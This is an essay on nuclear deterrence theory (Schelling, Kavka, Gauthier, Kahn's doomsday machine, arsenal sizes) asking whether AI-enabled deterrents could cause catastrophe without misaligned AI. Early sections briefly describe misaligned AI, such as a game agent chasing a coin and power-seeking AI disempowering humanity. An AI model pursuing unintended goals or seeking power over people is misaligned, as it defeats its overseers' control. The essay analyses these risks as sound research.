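# How states build world-threatening weapons without wanting to use them, and whether AI could repeat the pattern

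## The argument and the terms it uses

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not declare its arsenal. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union built so many that their full use could have killed a large share of humanity. Neither government wanted that outcome. Each relied on its ability to destroy an attacker in return to keep the other from attacking. The Soviet Union even built a system, Perimeter, to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. The puzzle is how governments that did not want a global catastrophe came to spend decades paying for weapons that could cause one.

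The puzzle bears on a common view about artificial intelligence. Very few people or states want a global catastrophe, the view goes, so AI that does what somebody wants is unlikely to cause one, and the main danger comes from AI that serves no one's intentions. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI risk, comes close to this view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He considers it much more likely that powerful AI systems will deliberately disempower humanity than that humanity will kill itself with "destructive physical technologies". *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, an essay about AI systems that learn to copy human behavior, also treats the desire for catastrophe as rare. It argues that if a human being ever gained total control over humanity, that person would very probably not accept human extinction. But this argument concerns someone who already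 has total control. No nuclear power has been in that position, and each of the two largest armed itself against a rival that it could not control.

The counter-argument takes the nuclear case as its model and runs in six steps.

1. States that did not want all or nearly all humans dead built world-threatening capabilities, that is, capabilities whose full use could kill a large share of humanity.
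2. They built them for deterrence, to prevent an attack by threatening a cost that would outweigh the attacker's gain.
3. A state that relies on deterrence has reason to make its retaliation hard to stop, because a rival that expects to block the retaliation has less to fear from it.
4. An error or an escalating conflict can trigger a system of this kind.
5. AI may make new deterrents possible that have the same features.
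6. A global catastrophe could therefore occur with no misaligned AI and with no one who wanted it.

The later sections test these steps. The conclusion is about what could happen, while the common view is about what is most likely, so both could be true. Someone who holds the common view can accept every step and still think that disaster through deterrence is improbable and that disaster through misaligned AI is much more likely. To refute the common view, the argument would also need an estimate of how probable each route is.

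The usual ways of sorting AI risks make the deterrence route easy to overlook. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a debate that revolves around two pathways to extinction, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI systems whose goals go against human interests. Misuse tends to suggest a wrongdoer. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), for instance, describes a "bad principal problem", in which better alignment does harm because the actor the AI serves wants to misuse it. A government that builds a deterrent need not be a bad principal in any ordinary sense, since almost everyone expects governments to defend against attack.

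Some authors do include such cases. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list an "AI race" separately from malicious use, by which they mean competition that compels actors to deploy unsafe AI or cede control to it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) mentions interactions among many agents as a pathway distinct from both misuse and misalignment. The closest match to the six-step argument is *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies worst-case outcomes. The overview argues that humanity could face catastrophe even after solving alignment. It judges war to be perhaps the most concerning route, because new technologies have often proved destructive in war and because AI-assisted bioweapons and autonomous cyberweapons look feasible soon. It also allows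 that automating military command might lower the risk in some scenarios by making decisions more precise and considered.

Christiano, too, has treated war as a separate matter. In an interview with Filan (2021), he imagined AI speeding up history so much that a nuclear war that would otherwise have been centuries away happens within a few years. He compared calling this an AI risk to calling nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought this was a reasonable way to classify risks, but one that would make a great many of them AI risks.

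### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening harm that outweighs the gain from it. A government that could seize a neighbor's province but would lose its own capital in return has reason not to attack. Weapons held for this purpose work without being fired, and if a state uses them in war, deterrence has failed.

A first strike is an attack that aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces. A second strike is the retaliation that the victim can still deliver afterwards. For example, if a first strike destroys a state's missile silos and bomber bases, that state could still launch a second strike on the attacker's cities from a submarine that was at sea. Much of nuclear planning concerns the survival of weapons like those on the submarine, because an attacker who could destroy them all would have no retaliation to fear.

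Decapitation is an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order the use of a state's weapons, even though the weapons may survive. A missile could do this by hitting the capital while the president and the cabinet are meeting there. The worry dates from early in the Cold War. In June 1950 Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Strategic Air Command, made a secret agreement with the general whose base stored the command's bombs. It allowed LeMay's command to take control of the bombs if a nuclear attack came and contact with the president failed. LeMay said he had no idea who the president might be after a bomb had hit Washington.

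LeMay's agreement was a small part of nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, sensors, communications and rules through which a state orders the use of nuclear weapons or holds them back. In an ordinary American launch, the president's order would pass through a command center to the crews, who would check its codes before acting. The system has to deliver a genuine order during an attack and also block a false or unauthorized one, and a change that helps with one of these tasks can easily hurt the other.

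Early warning is the detection of an attack while the missiles are still on their way. For example, a satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, and some minutes later a radar finds the warhead and tracks it. This allows leaders to launch on warning, which means firing their own missiles after sensors report an attack but before any incoming missile has landed. Launching on warning saves missiles that the attack would have destroyed in their silos, but leaders who do it are acting on sensor reports alone.

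### Misaligned and intent-aligned AI

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, gives a small example. Developers trained an AI to win a simple video game race in which a coin always lay along the way. The system learned to go for the coin. When the coin later appeared off the shortest route, the system kept veering toward it and sometimes lost the race.

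The serious worry is about far more capable systems. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) set out the usual reasoning that, because power and resources help with almost any goal, an AI whose goals differed from ours would have reason to dominate humanity if it could.

An intent-aligned AI tries to do what the person or body it serves wants, whether or not it succeeds. Christiano used the term in this sense in his conversation with Filan. An assistant that buys apples for a user who prefers oranges is still intent-aligned if it mistakenly believed the user liked apples. So is an AI that scans radar data for a government and reports missiles where there are none, as long as it was trying to report accurately. The argument's conclusion therefore does not rule out catastrophes that begin with an AI's mistake.

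The definition also doesn't specify whom the AI serves, which leaves the argument open to challenge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "alignment target" for the group whose goals an AI is supposed to share. If the target is every being with moral standing, they point out, then alignment itself no longer invites misuse, because there is nobody outside the group for the AI to disregard. An AI that runs one state's deterrent threatens another state's population, so it could hardly count as aligned with both.

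*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* argues for a wider standard of this kind. (AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, and "x-risk" is existential risk.) It says AI should follow values that a society has settled democratically, because otherwise people with conflicting intentions would each command a powerful system. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, has a related worry that giving everyone AI aligned with their own wishes would not automatically make society better able to survive, and might hasten a destructive outcome. Under the wider standard, the AI inside a national deterrent might count as misaligned, which would make the six-step argument's conclusion false as worded, though the danger would be the same. The argument uses the narrow sense of alignment, which is also the one most technical research pursues, according to the essay on intent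 alignment.

### Four attitudes to a disaster

The phrase "no one wanted it" also needs some care, because a person or government can take at least four attitudes toward a disaster.

An omnicidal actor wants all or nearly all humans dead, perhaps because it believes human life is mostly suffering and ought to end. Another actor might use such a disaster as a means to a different goal. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a robotics company at war with several governments that releases lethal pathogens and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most humans die. The company wanted its own safety and would presumably have accepted a less destructive way to get it.

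A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a stated condition is met. A government that orders its submarine crews to fire if its cities are destroyed has such an intention, and may sincerely hope that the condition is never met. By contrast, a government accepts a risk when it keeps its missiles ready to launch within minutes, knowing that a false alarm could start a war. The same government may conditionally intend to destroy its enemy and merely accept a risk that the war would also kill hundreds of millions of people in countries that took no part.

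Few actors want a global catastrophe, but this observation leaves out actors who hold the last two attitudes. Any state that means its nuclear threats conditionally intends to kill on an enormous scale, whatever its leaders feel about doing so.

Critch and Tsimerman use a coarser test, sorting their imagined catastrophes by whether they resulted from an intent to kill. One of their scenarios is very close to the six-step argument. Governments use fleets of millions of AI-controlled drones to defend their borders and write "red lines" into the software, sometimes to look tough during negotiations. When a state crosses a line, the drones counterattack immediately and too hard, which crosses one of that state's own red lines. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it difficult in practice and fear looking weak at home. The fighting spreads until almost everyone is dead.

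Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional omnicide by states. They appeal to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a mass killing that results from one intended murder is also murder. That may be the right way to assign blame, but it is less useful for understanding where disasters come from, because it groups a government that wanted a secure border with one that set out to exterminate humanity. The conclusion of the six-step argument is compatible with a great deal of intentional killing. It rules out only that anyone sought the global result, as an end or as a means.

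### Extinction and the death of a large share of humanity

Critch and Tsimerman use "omnicide" to include the death of almost all humans, as well as extinction. A war that killed half of the world's eight billion people would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it would leave about four billion alive, so it would fall well short of omnicide.

If the catastrophe is the death of a large share of humanity, the Cold War arsenals are direct examples of what the argument describes, and AI would only have to repeat or worsen a danger that already exists. If the catastrophe is extinction, the arsenals are a looser analogy, and a defender of the argument would have to show that nuclear war or some future deterrent could kill everyone. Deterrence gives states no obvious reason to build anything so lethal, because the threat of losing its major cities is already enough to deter almost any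 government. Extinction would more plausibly be an unintended result of a weapon that spread further than its makers expected, or of a war that escalated far beyond the dispute that started it.

The choice of threshold also affects how the two dangers compare. Many people who worry about misaligned AI care most about permanent losses, and the argument in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* ends in humanity's permanent disempowerment, which need not involve mass death. Christiano told Filan that he draws no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses, and thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. In 2021 he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. By this measure, an irreversible takeover that killed no one might be worse than a war that killed billions but left survivors who could rebuild.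 Someone who counts the deaths of people now alive would rank the war as worse.

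## Why a state would threaten what it does not want to do

Suppose a government threatens nuclear retaliation, but an enemy's missiles land anyway. Firing back would now kill millions of people in the attacking country without saving anyone at home. The credibility problem is that an enemy who foresees this may doubt that the government would fire back, and an enemy with enough doubt has little reason to hold off.

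In *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of the RAND Corporation strategist's writings, Wohlstetter (2010) quotes Kahn on how a president would decide whether to retaliate after an attack. Kahn thought that a president whose anger had cooled would see that nothing could undo the damage, and that revenge might make less sense than making the best of a bad situation. According to Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, an influential school of strategists in the 1950s had already conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, yet still relied on threatening one.

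### The condition for deterrence

A potential attacker has to weigh three things: G, what it would gain by attacking; L, what it would lose if the victim retaliated; and q, the chance that the victim would retaliate. Attacking is worth G − q × L to it, and holding back is worth zero. So the threat deters when

q × L > G.

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by seizing a province and lose 1,000 if the other side retaliated with nuclear weapons. Any chance of retaliation above 1 percent is then enough to deter it. At half a percent, the expected loss is only 5, so attacking is still worthwhile. If the attacker is sure that no retaliation will come, no threatened loss, however large, will deter it.

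The q in this condition is the attacker's estimate, so a state that would never retaliate is safe as long as its enemy believes it would, and a secret determination to retaliate gives no protection. The gain G also depends on what the attacker expects to happen if it holds back. A government that believes its rival is about to strike may see an advantage in striking first, even if it wants nothing that the rival has. Kahn warned against frightening an enemy so badly that it would prefer "a fearful end" to endless fear.

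Nuclear weapons made L enormous, so the hard part became q. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, explains that in earlier wars a state usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could inflict the worst damage on the enemy's country. A nuclear state can devastate a country while its army is intact, but this does not prevent retaliation. Slantchev argues that threats to use nuclear weapons therefore lost their credibility once both superpowers had second-strike forces.

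A state's reluctance to carry out its threat is clearest when it has threatened to use nuclear weapons first, for example to defend an ally, because doing so would bring destruction on itself. A state that has already lost its cities has less to lose by retaliating, but it would gain nothing by it. The hardest case may be a limited attack, where the victim has suffered badly but still has most of its population to lose if it retaliates.

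### Schelling's two answers

The best-known answers come from the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). One is that a government can use a commitment device, an arrangement that makes retaliation automatic or very hard to avoid, if the enemy doubts it would choose to retaliate. The American garrison in West Berlin, one of Schelling's examples, was far too small to stop a Soviet army. But an attack on the city would have killed American soldiers, and a president would then have found it very hard to stay out of the war.

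A state can gain by having fewer options. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka takes from Schelling the observation that someone who wants to deter can also benefit from being irrational or lacking information. A small country may escape invasion because everyone knows that it would resist, even if resistance would be suicidal. A government can also hand retaliation over to others, and Kavka mentions that strategists had considered using people with a known appetite for revenge or machines programmed to retaliate automatically. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz have used survey experiments to test whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable.

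A commitment device has to be visible to the enemy and hard to undo. If its owner could easily switch it off after an attack, the enemy could expect the owner to do so. But being hard to undo also makes the device dangerous when a reported attack turns out to be a false alarm, or when the enemy has misunderstood which actions would trigger it.

Schelling's other answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government may be unable to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a war that would destroy it, but it can take steps that make such a war more likely and let the enemy worry that events will get out of hand. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he pictured two people in a rowboat. If one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the threat isn't believed, but rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive.

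This can work because, when L is 1,000 and G is 10, the government needs only to create a chance of war slightly above 1 percent to meet the condition for deterrence. It doesn't have to persuade the enemy that it would choose war. Kahn similarly argued that while criminals may respond best to the certainty of a small punishment, nations may be deterred better by a small risk of utter destruction than by the certainty of lesser damage.

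Slantchev doubts that anyone could use such a strategy precisely, because nobody can measure the risks. A risk also works only if the side it is meant to restrain knows about it, as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows. Soviet commanders in Cuba could have fired nuclear missiles on their own if an American invasion had cut them off from Moscow. The Americans did not know this, so it could not restrain them, but Khrushchev knew, and Slantchev thinks it helped make him back down.

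According to Schelling's second answer, a deterrent works partly because it carries some danger of a war that nobody chooses. A government that removed all of that danger would be left with its original threat, which its enemy found hard to believe.

### Kavka on intending what it would be wrong to do

While Schelling asked how a threat could be made believable, Kavka asked whether a good person could sincerely make it. He imagined a superpower, N, that sees the threat of nuclear retaliation as its only reliable protection against nuclear attack or blackmail. N expects the threat to work if it is sincere, and fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. N also knows that retaliating would be wrong because it would kill many millions of innocent people, wreck the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

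Kavka calls N's position a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if it reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. It probably has to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense.
2. The intention would very probably prevent the offense.
3. The offense and the retaliation would both do very great harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offense or less.
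4. If the offense happened anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka's argument also needs the moral premise that one ought to perform the act with the best expected consequences when the stakes are very high. To make this premise acceptable to people who reject utilitarianism, he limits it to cases in which the stakes are harms, people would probably suffer serious injustice if the agent did something else, and the act carries at most a small risk that the agent will do something inherently evil. Someone who thinks that deliberately killing the innocent is always wrong could accept this, unless they also think it is always wrong to run a small risk of doing so.

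Retaliating would be wrong under the fourth condition, but the first three imply that forming the intention to retaliate greatly reduces the expected harm. Suppose that the attack and the retaliation would each kill 100 million people, and that the intention cuts the chance of attack from 10 percent to 1 percent. Expected deaths fall from 10 million to 2 million, even though an attack would now lead to twice as many deaths. The moral premise therefore requires N to form the intention, so it is right for N to intend something that it would be wrong for N to do.

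This contradicts what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intending to do what one knows to be wrong is itself wrong. The principle seems to hold for conditional intentions as well. If I intend to kill my neighbor the next time he insults me, and he happens never to insult me again, I am about as bad as if I had killed him. Kavka replies that deterrent intentions are unusual. Normally we want to form an intention because we want to do the thing intended. N may have no desire at all to retaliate, and wants to intend it only because of the effect on the enemy. If the intention has that effect, the occasion to retaliate never arises.

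Two further paradoxes complicate this position. A rational and morally good agent could not form the intention, even by making a vow, because it cannot be disposed to do something it sees conclusive reasons against. So a good agent that sees it ought to have the intention would have to become worse, for example by undergoing re-education that taught it to value revenge above innocent lives. And an agent already vengeful enough to deter might be wrong to reform. Kavka suggests that the nations in the balance of terror may be examples.

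Anthony Kenny and others had used the Wrongful Intentions Principle to condemn nuclear deterrence outright. They argued that since it would be wrong to massacre civilians, it is wrong to intend to do so, even conditionally. Kavka thinks this argument presents only one side of a paradox and applies the principle in just the kind of case where it is most doubtful. But he sees no entirely satisfactory way out, because rejecting his moral premise means ignoring consequences when millions of lives depend on them, while accepting it means giving up firm beliefs about virtue.

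A more practical objection is that N could bluff. Kavka grants that bluffing is usually promising and that real cases of his special situation may therefore be rare. But he adds that bluffing is harder for a group that decides collectively, and that writers on strategy, including Kahn, often insisted that deterrence required a real intention to retaliate.

The third condition also limits the argument, because it requires the retaliation to do roughly no more harm than the offense. If N's retaliation might destroy the human race, it is hard to see how N could satisfy that condition unless the chance were very small. Kavka's reasoning could justify a sincere threat to answer one massacre with another of similar size, but it does not support a threat to answer an attack on one country by killing everybody.

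### Gauthier's defense of carrying out the threat

In 1984, the philosopher David Gauthier went further than Kavka, arguing that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it is also rational to retaliate. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his reasoning. An agent whose only concern is to minimize harm does best by intending to retaliate, since the intention will probably prevent the attack, so the intention is rational. But nobody can rationally intend an act that would be irrational to perform. Retaliating must therefore be rational too, even though it will only add to the harm.

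This argument seems to infer that a claim is true because it would be useful if it were. Gauthier defends it by judging whether a disposition is rational before judging the acts that follow from it. Someone who picks the best act on every occasion will never retaliate, and an enemy who knows this will attack. Someone who picks the best disposition and then acts on it can deter the enemy, and can expect to do better. Gauthier concludes that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was best to adopt, whether or not the act itself does any good.

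The philosopher Mark Vorobej accepted this standard but argued that it undermines the conclusion. Being disposed to retaliate is best before an attack, but once the attack comes, deterrence has failed and it is best to be disposed not to retaliate. A person who chooses dispositions for their results should therefore drop the old one, and since this is foreseeable, the original intention was irrational too. Gauthier could answer that the best kind of person to be is one who sticks to earlier dispositions. MacIntosh replies that the same objection applies, because once the missiles have landed, it is better to be a person who reconsiders.

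MacIntosh himself defends retaliation differently. He thinks it can be rational to change one's preferences when the new ones would better satisfy the old. On this view, an agent who wants to minimize harm should come to prefer retaliating if attacked, and would then be rational to retaliate. This keeps the usual idea that rational acts satisfy preferences, but it looks much like the self-corruption that troubled Kavka, because the agent ends up wanting to kill millions of people for no purpose it would have recognized before the change.

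The philosopher David Lewis sided with Kavka. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he argued that forming the intention to retaliate and retaliating are two acts on different days, so one can be right and the other wrong without inconsistency. He thought it sad that the right act may cause the wrong one if deterrence fails. Brams and Kilgour objected from game theory that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if some prior commitment ensures that the victim will carry out the threat. If they are right, carrying out the threat depends on a commitment that Gauthier's theory of rationality does not supply.

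Gauthier later gave up this defense. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) compares promises and threats through two stories about farmers. In one, a farmer gets help with his harvest by sincerely assuring a neighbor that he will help in return. Keeping his word takes some work, but he is still better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone. In the other, a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbor stops contributing. If the neighbor stops anyway and the farmer carries out the threat, he loses the use of the lane and is worse off than if he had never threatened. Gauthier proposed that honoring a commitment is rational only if it leaves one better off than making no commitment. Keeping an assurance can pass this test, but carrying out a failed threat normally cannot. He wrote that if this account was correct, his earlier defense of deterrence was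 mistaken, and that he would not be altogether unhappy about that.

I think Gauthier was right to give up his 1984 argument, because it does not remove the victim's reason not to retaliate after an attack.

Even so, a machine or subordinate that retaliates automatically does not need a good reason to do so after an attack. A government that relies on one makes the whole decision in peacetime, when the threat may still deter an attack.

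### Whether real nuclear deterrence needs such threats

Lewis thought that no president would ever face the situation philosophers had described, in which a counterattack could only be revenge. After a large attack, a president would know that many nuclear weapons had exploded and roughly where some of them had, but not how much of his country was left or how many weapons the enemy still held. A counterattack might destroy those weapons or stop the war. It might also provoke a further attack, or come too late to help anyone. Because he could not know that only revenge remained, a decision to fire might be a justified gamble.

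A government could therefore intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it seemed right at the time. Lewis thought this was frightening enough to deter an enemy, because even a strike limited to the enemy's remaining missiles would kill huge numbers of people, and the enemy could never be sure that an angry government would stop there. He pointed out that a much smaller American arsenal had seemed enough to deter Stalin.

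Kenny's *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) distinguishes people who defend deterrence because some uses of nuclear weapons may be legitimate from people who defend it while condemning every use. Lewis is in the first group. Kenny and Kavka suspected that his position still depended on threatening an illegitimate use, because the fear of a final, useless salvo against cities might be what keeps a war limited. Lewis answered that a government under such an attack could not tell that it was the final one.

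If Lewis was right, states needed commitment devices less than many strategists supposed. But a government that believes its threats lack credibility still has a motive to build devices that make retaliation more certain, even if its enemy is already thoroughly deterred.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) takes the idea of commitment to its limit with an imaginary device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function is to destroy all human life. Its owner buries it thousands of feet underground and connects it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device without any human involvement.

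Kahn used the machine to test common ideas about deterrence. Wohlstetter lists the six qualities Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The machine does extremely well on the first three. No loss could be more frightening than the death of everyone, the enemy could not prevent it by killing the American leadership, and the threat would not depend on a president whose resolve the enemy could doubt. In the deterrence condition, L is as large as it can be and q is close to one.

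Such a device might also be cheap. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked with Kahn at RAND, recalled in an excerpt published by WTTW that Kahn thought he could design one and that it would take no more than ten years to produce. According to Time magazine, the physicist W. H. Clark wrote that the United States and Russia could already build "near-Doomsday bombs" that were disturbingly simple and inexpensive.

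Accidents are a more serious problem. Kahn called the machine an ideal deterrent to a direct attack only if one ignored things like coding errors. The machine also fails the last criterion by design. An owner who could stop it after an attack would have every reason to, since that would save whoever was still alive. The enemy would know this, so the threat would again lack credibility. To make the threat fully inexorable, the owner has to give up control of the machine.

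Kahn also described two companion devices. The first, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, would extend the threat to lesser provocations. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) distinguished three tasks: deterring a direct attack, deterring other very provocative acts, and discouraging smaller aggression through limited countermeasures. The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would try to do all three. The United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviet Union must not do, the machine's computer would follow world affairs, and any violation would end the world.

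The Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own code. Kahn expected the two codes to conflict at once, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a doomsday machine. A commitment works best for whoever makes it first, but if two governments commit to incompatible demands, neither can back down.

The Homicide Pact Machine is less extreme. If deterrence failed, the two sides would automatically destroy each other, but neither would be trying to kill the rest of humanity. Kahn thought it shared many of the doomsday machine's faults to a lesser degree. Its main advantage was that its owner would be killed by the enemy's weapons instead of its own, which he said policymakers preferred. He considered the idea especially dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after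 the country's leaders were killed, resembles this device more than the doomsday machine.

Kahn rejected the doomsday machine even though he thought it would maximize the chance that deterrence worked. He argued that one must also consider what happens if deterrence fails, and that failure in this case "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." He also objected to a machine that leaders could reliably control, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over the whole world. And he expected a rival to see building such a machine as the worst provocation short of an attack, though some people might find it worse than an attack.

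He had worried that some colonel would hear about the idea and draw up a requirement for one, but he found almost everyone against it. He thought most decision-makers would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions close to surrender, than build one. He cited moral and political objections and the dislike of a device aimed at one's own people, but his main explanation was that the United States and the Soviet Union were both fairly content with the existing order and had a lot to lose. He was less confident about other countries. Elsewhere in the book, he wrote that a state could become rich and technically advanced and still be desperate or ambitious enough to gamble everything.

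### A worked example of private and global loss

Kahn's objections concern everyone the machine would kill, but a government that considered only its own country might reach a different conclusion. In an example with invented numbers, a state faces a 2 percent chance of nuclear attack each year, and an attack would do 150 units of harm to the world, including 100 to the state itself. If the state built a doomsday machine, the yearly chance of an attack or a false trigger would be 0.15 percent, but either one would do 5,000 units of harm to the world, including 120 to the state.

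| | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of disaster | 2% | 0.15% |
| Cost to the state | 100 | 120 |
| Cost to the world, including the state | 150 | 5,000 |
| State's expected yearly loss | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| World's expected yearly loss | 3.0 | 7.5 |

The machine cuts the state's expected loss by more than 90% but makes the world's two and a half times as large. Both results come from the same events and probabilities, and they differ because the state can lose only its own country. An ordinary nuclear attack would destroy most of what the state has, so the end of the world adds only 20 to its loss. The world as a whole would lose 5,000, but 4,880 of that falls on other people, and a government that considers only its own losses does not count it.

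Kahn warned against threatening neutral countries. He wrote that perhaps two-thirds of the world's inhabitants "do not feel it is their quarrel but feel it is their world." These people would bear most of the harm in the example, and they have no say in whether the state builds the machine.

Under different assumptions, the machine could benefit the world as well as the state. The world would gain if the yearly chance of disaster with the machine were below 0.06 percent. Even at the original 0.15 percent, the world would gain if such a disaster caused it a loss of less than 2,000, or if the chance of attack without the machine were above 5 percent a year. An ordinary nuclear war might also be far worse than assumed, perhaps because smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests everywhere. If such a war caused a loss of more than 375 instead of 150, the machine would again reduce the world's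 expected loss.

On these numbers, the state would refuse the machine if the combined chance of attack and false trigger rose above about 1.7 percent a year. That leaves a wide range, from 0.06 to 1.7 percent, in which the machine is good for the state and bad for the world. The state would also refuse if it gave harm to foreigners even 30 percent of the weight it gave to harm at home, or if its leaders counted human extinction as more than thirteen times as bad for their country as an ordinary attack. They might do so because extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild the country and no one to remember it.

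The reactions Kahn met suggest that real leaders do care about such things, or at least do not reason purely by expected loss. When he asked people to choose between a system with a 1 percent risk of accidental war and one safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack, most chose the second. An aversion to causing a disaster oneself may protect the world better than calculating expected losses does. This aversion is probably weaker for less obviously monstrous devices, where leaders can tell themselves that the risk to outsiders is small.

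The example also leaves out the rival's response. If a rival builds a machine too, adding another 0.15 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster, each state's expected loss is 0.36, still far below the original 2.0, but the world's rises to 15. Any other state that faces a 2 percent chance of attack has the same reason to build one. If every new machine adds the same risk, eleven states could own one and each would still be better off than when nobody did, though the world's expected yearly loss would be 82.5. With a twelfth machine, all the owners would be worse off than at the start, but none could improve its own position by dismantling its machine alone.

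## How deterrence produced arsenals far larger than any war aim

Kahn found hardly anyone who would build a doomsday machine, but by 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union together had more than 60,000 ordinary nuclear warheads. The United States had two at the end of 1945 and about 300 in 1950. Its stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to declassified government figures. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, stayed far behind through the 1960s and overtook the United States in the late 1970s. Moscow never published its totals, and outside estimates of its 1986 peak range from about 40,000 to 45,000.

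Both stockpiles are much smaller today. In January 2026 the United States had an estimated 3,700 usable warheads and Russia 4,400, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The rounded figures below exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia |
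|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 300 | 5 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1967 | 31,300 | 8,400 |
| 1986 | 23,300 | 40,000 |
| 2026 | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The world total for 2026 is 9,745 warheads, or 12,187 including retired ones. China comes third with about 620, and the other six nuclear states have between 60 and 290 each. Roughly 2,100 to 2,200 warheads, nearly all American or Russian, are on missiles at high alert.

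No treaty now limits the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). It expired in February 2026. The two governments reportedly agreed informally to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor, though Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, saw little agreement on what it might contain. Russia also offered to keep to the warhead cap for another year if the United States did the same. Moscow says it got no answer, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman was still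 complaining about the delay in late September.

On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has no numerical limits or deadline. An analyst interviewed for Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) thought China had managed to avoid committing to three-way negotiations.

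### Surviving a first strike

In the 1950s many Western writers thought a few bombs would deter anyone. The journalist Richard Rovere imagined the Russians with ten thousand warheads, each on its own missile, and the Americans with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He wrote that a Russian attack would still appeal only to an insane adventurer. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter put the chance that one of the bombers would survive the attack at about one in a million, even in a shelter that could withstand anything outside the bomb's crater.

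He argued that a second-strike force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an enemy attack, receive the order to retaliate, have enough fuel to reach the enemy, penetrate the enemy's defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

Losses at successive obstacles multiply. If D warheads must arrive, and s, r and p are the fractions that survive the first strike, work properly and penetrate the defenses, the state needs

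N = D / (s × r × p).

Suppose that 400 warheads must reach their targets, and that 50 percent survive an enemy attack, 80 percent of the survivors work and 80 percent of those get through the enemy's defenses. The state needs 400 / 0.32, or 1,250 warheads. If the enemy improves its missiles and only 25 percent survive, the requirement doubles to 2,500, although the state wants to do no more damage. A missile defense that halved the fraction getting through would also double the requirement.

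When the enemy sees the first state buy another 1,250 warheads, it may expect fewer of its own to survive, and so buy more itself. But a state can also protect the warheads it has. If it puts them on submarines and 90 percent survive, it needs only about 700. Wohlstetter did not think numbers alone would solve the problem and wanted a mixture of protective measures. He warned that spreading bombers over more bases was worthwhile only up to a point, because building a base costs far more than delivering one extra weapon to destroy it.

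### Assured destruction

The 400 in this example also needs a justification. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, offered one in his standard of "assured destruction", the damage that American forces had to be able to do to the Soviet Union after absorbing a first strike. In 1965 he set it at a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered it to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

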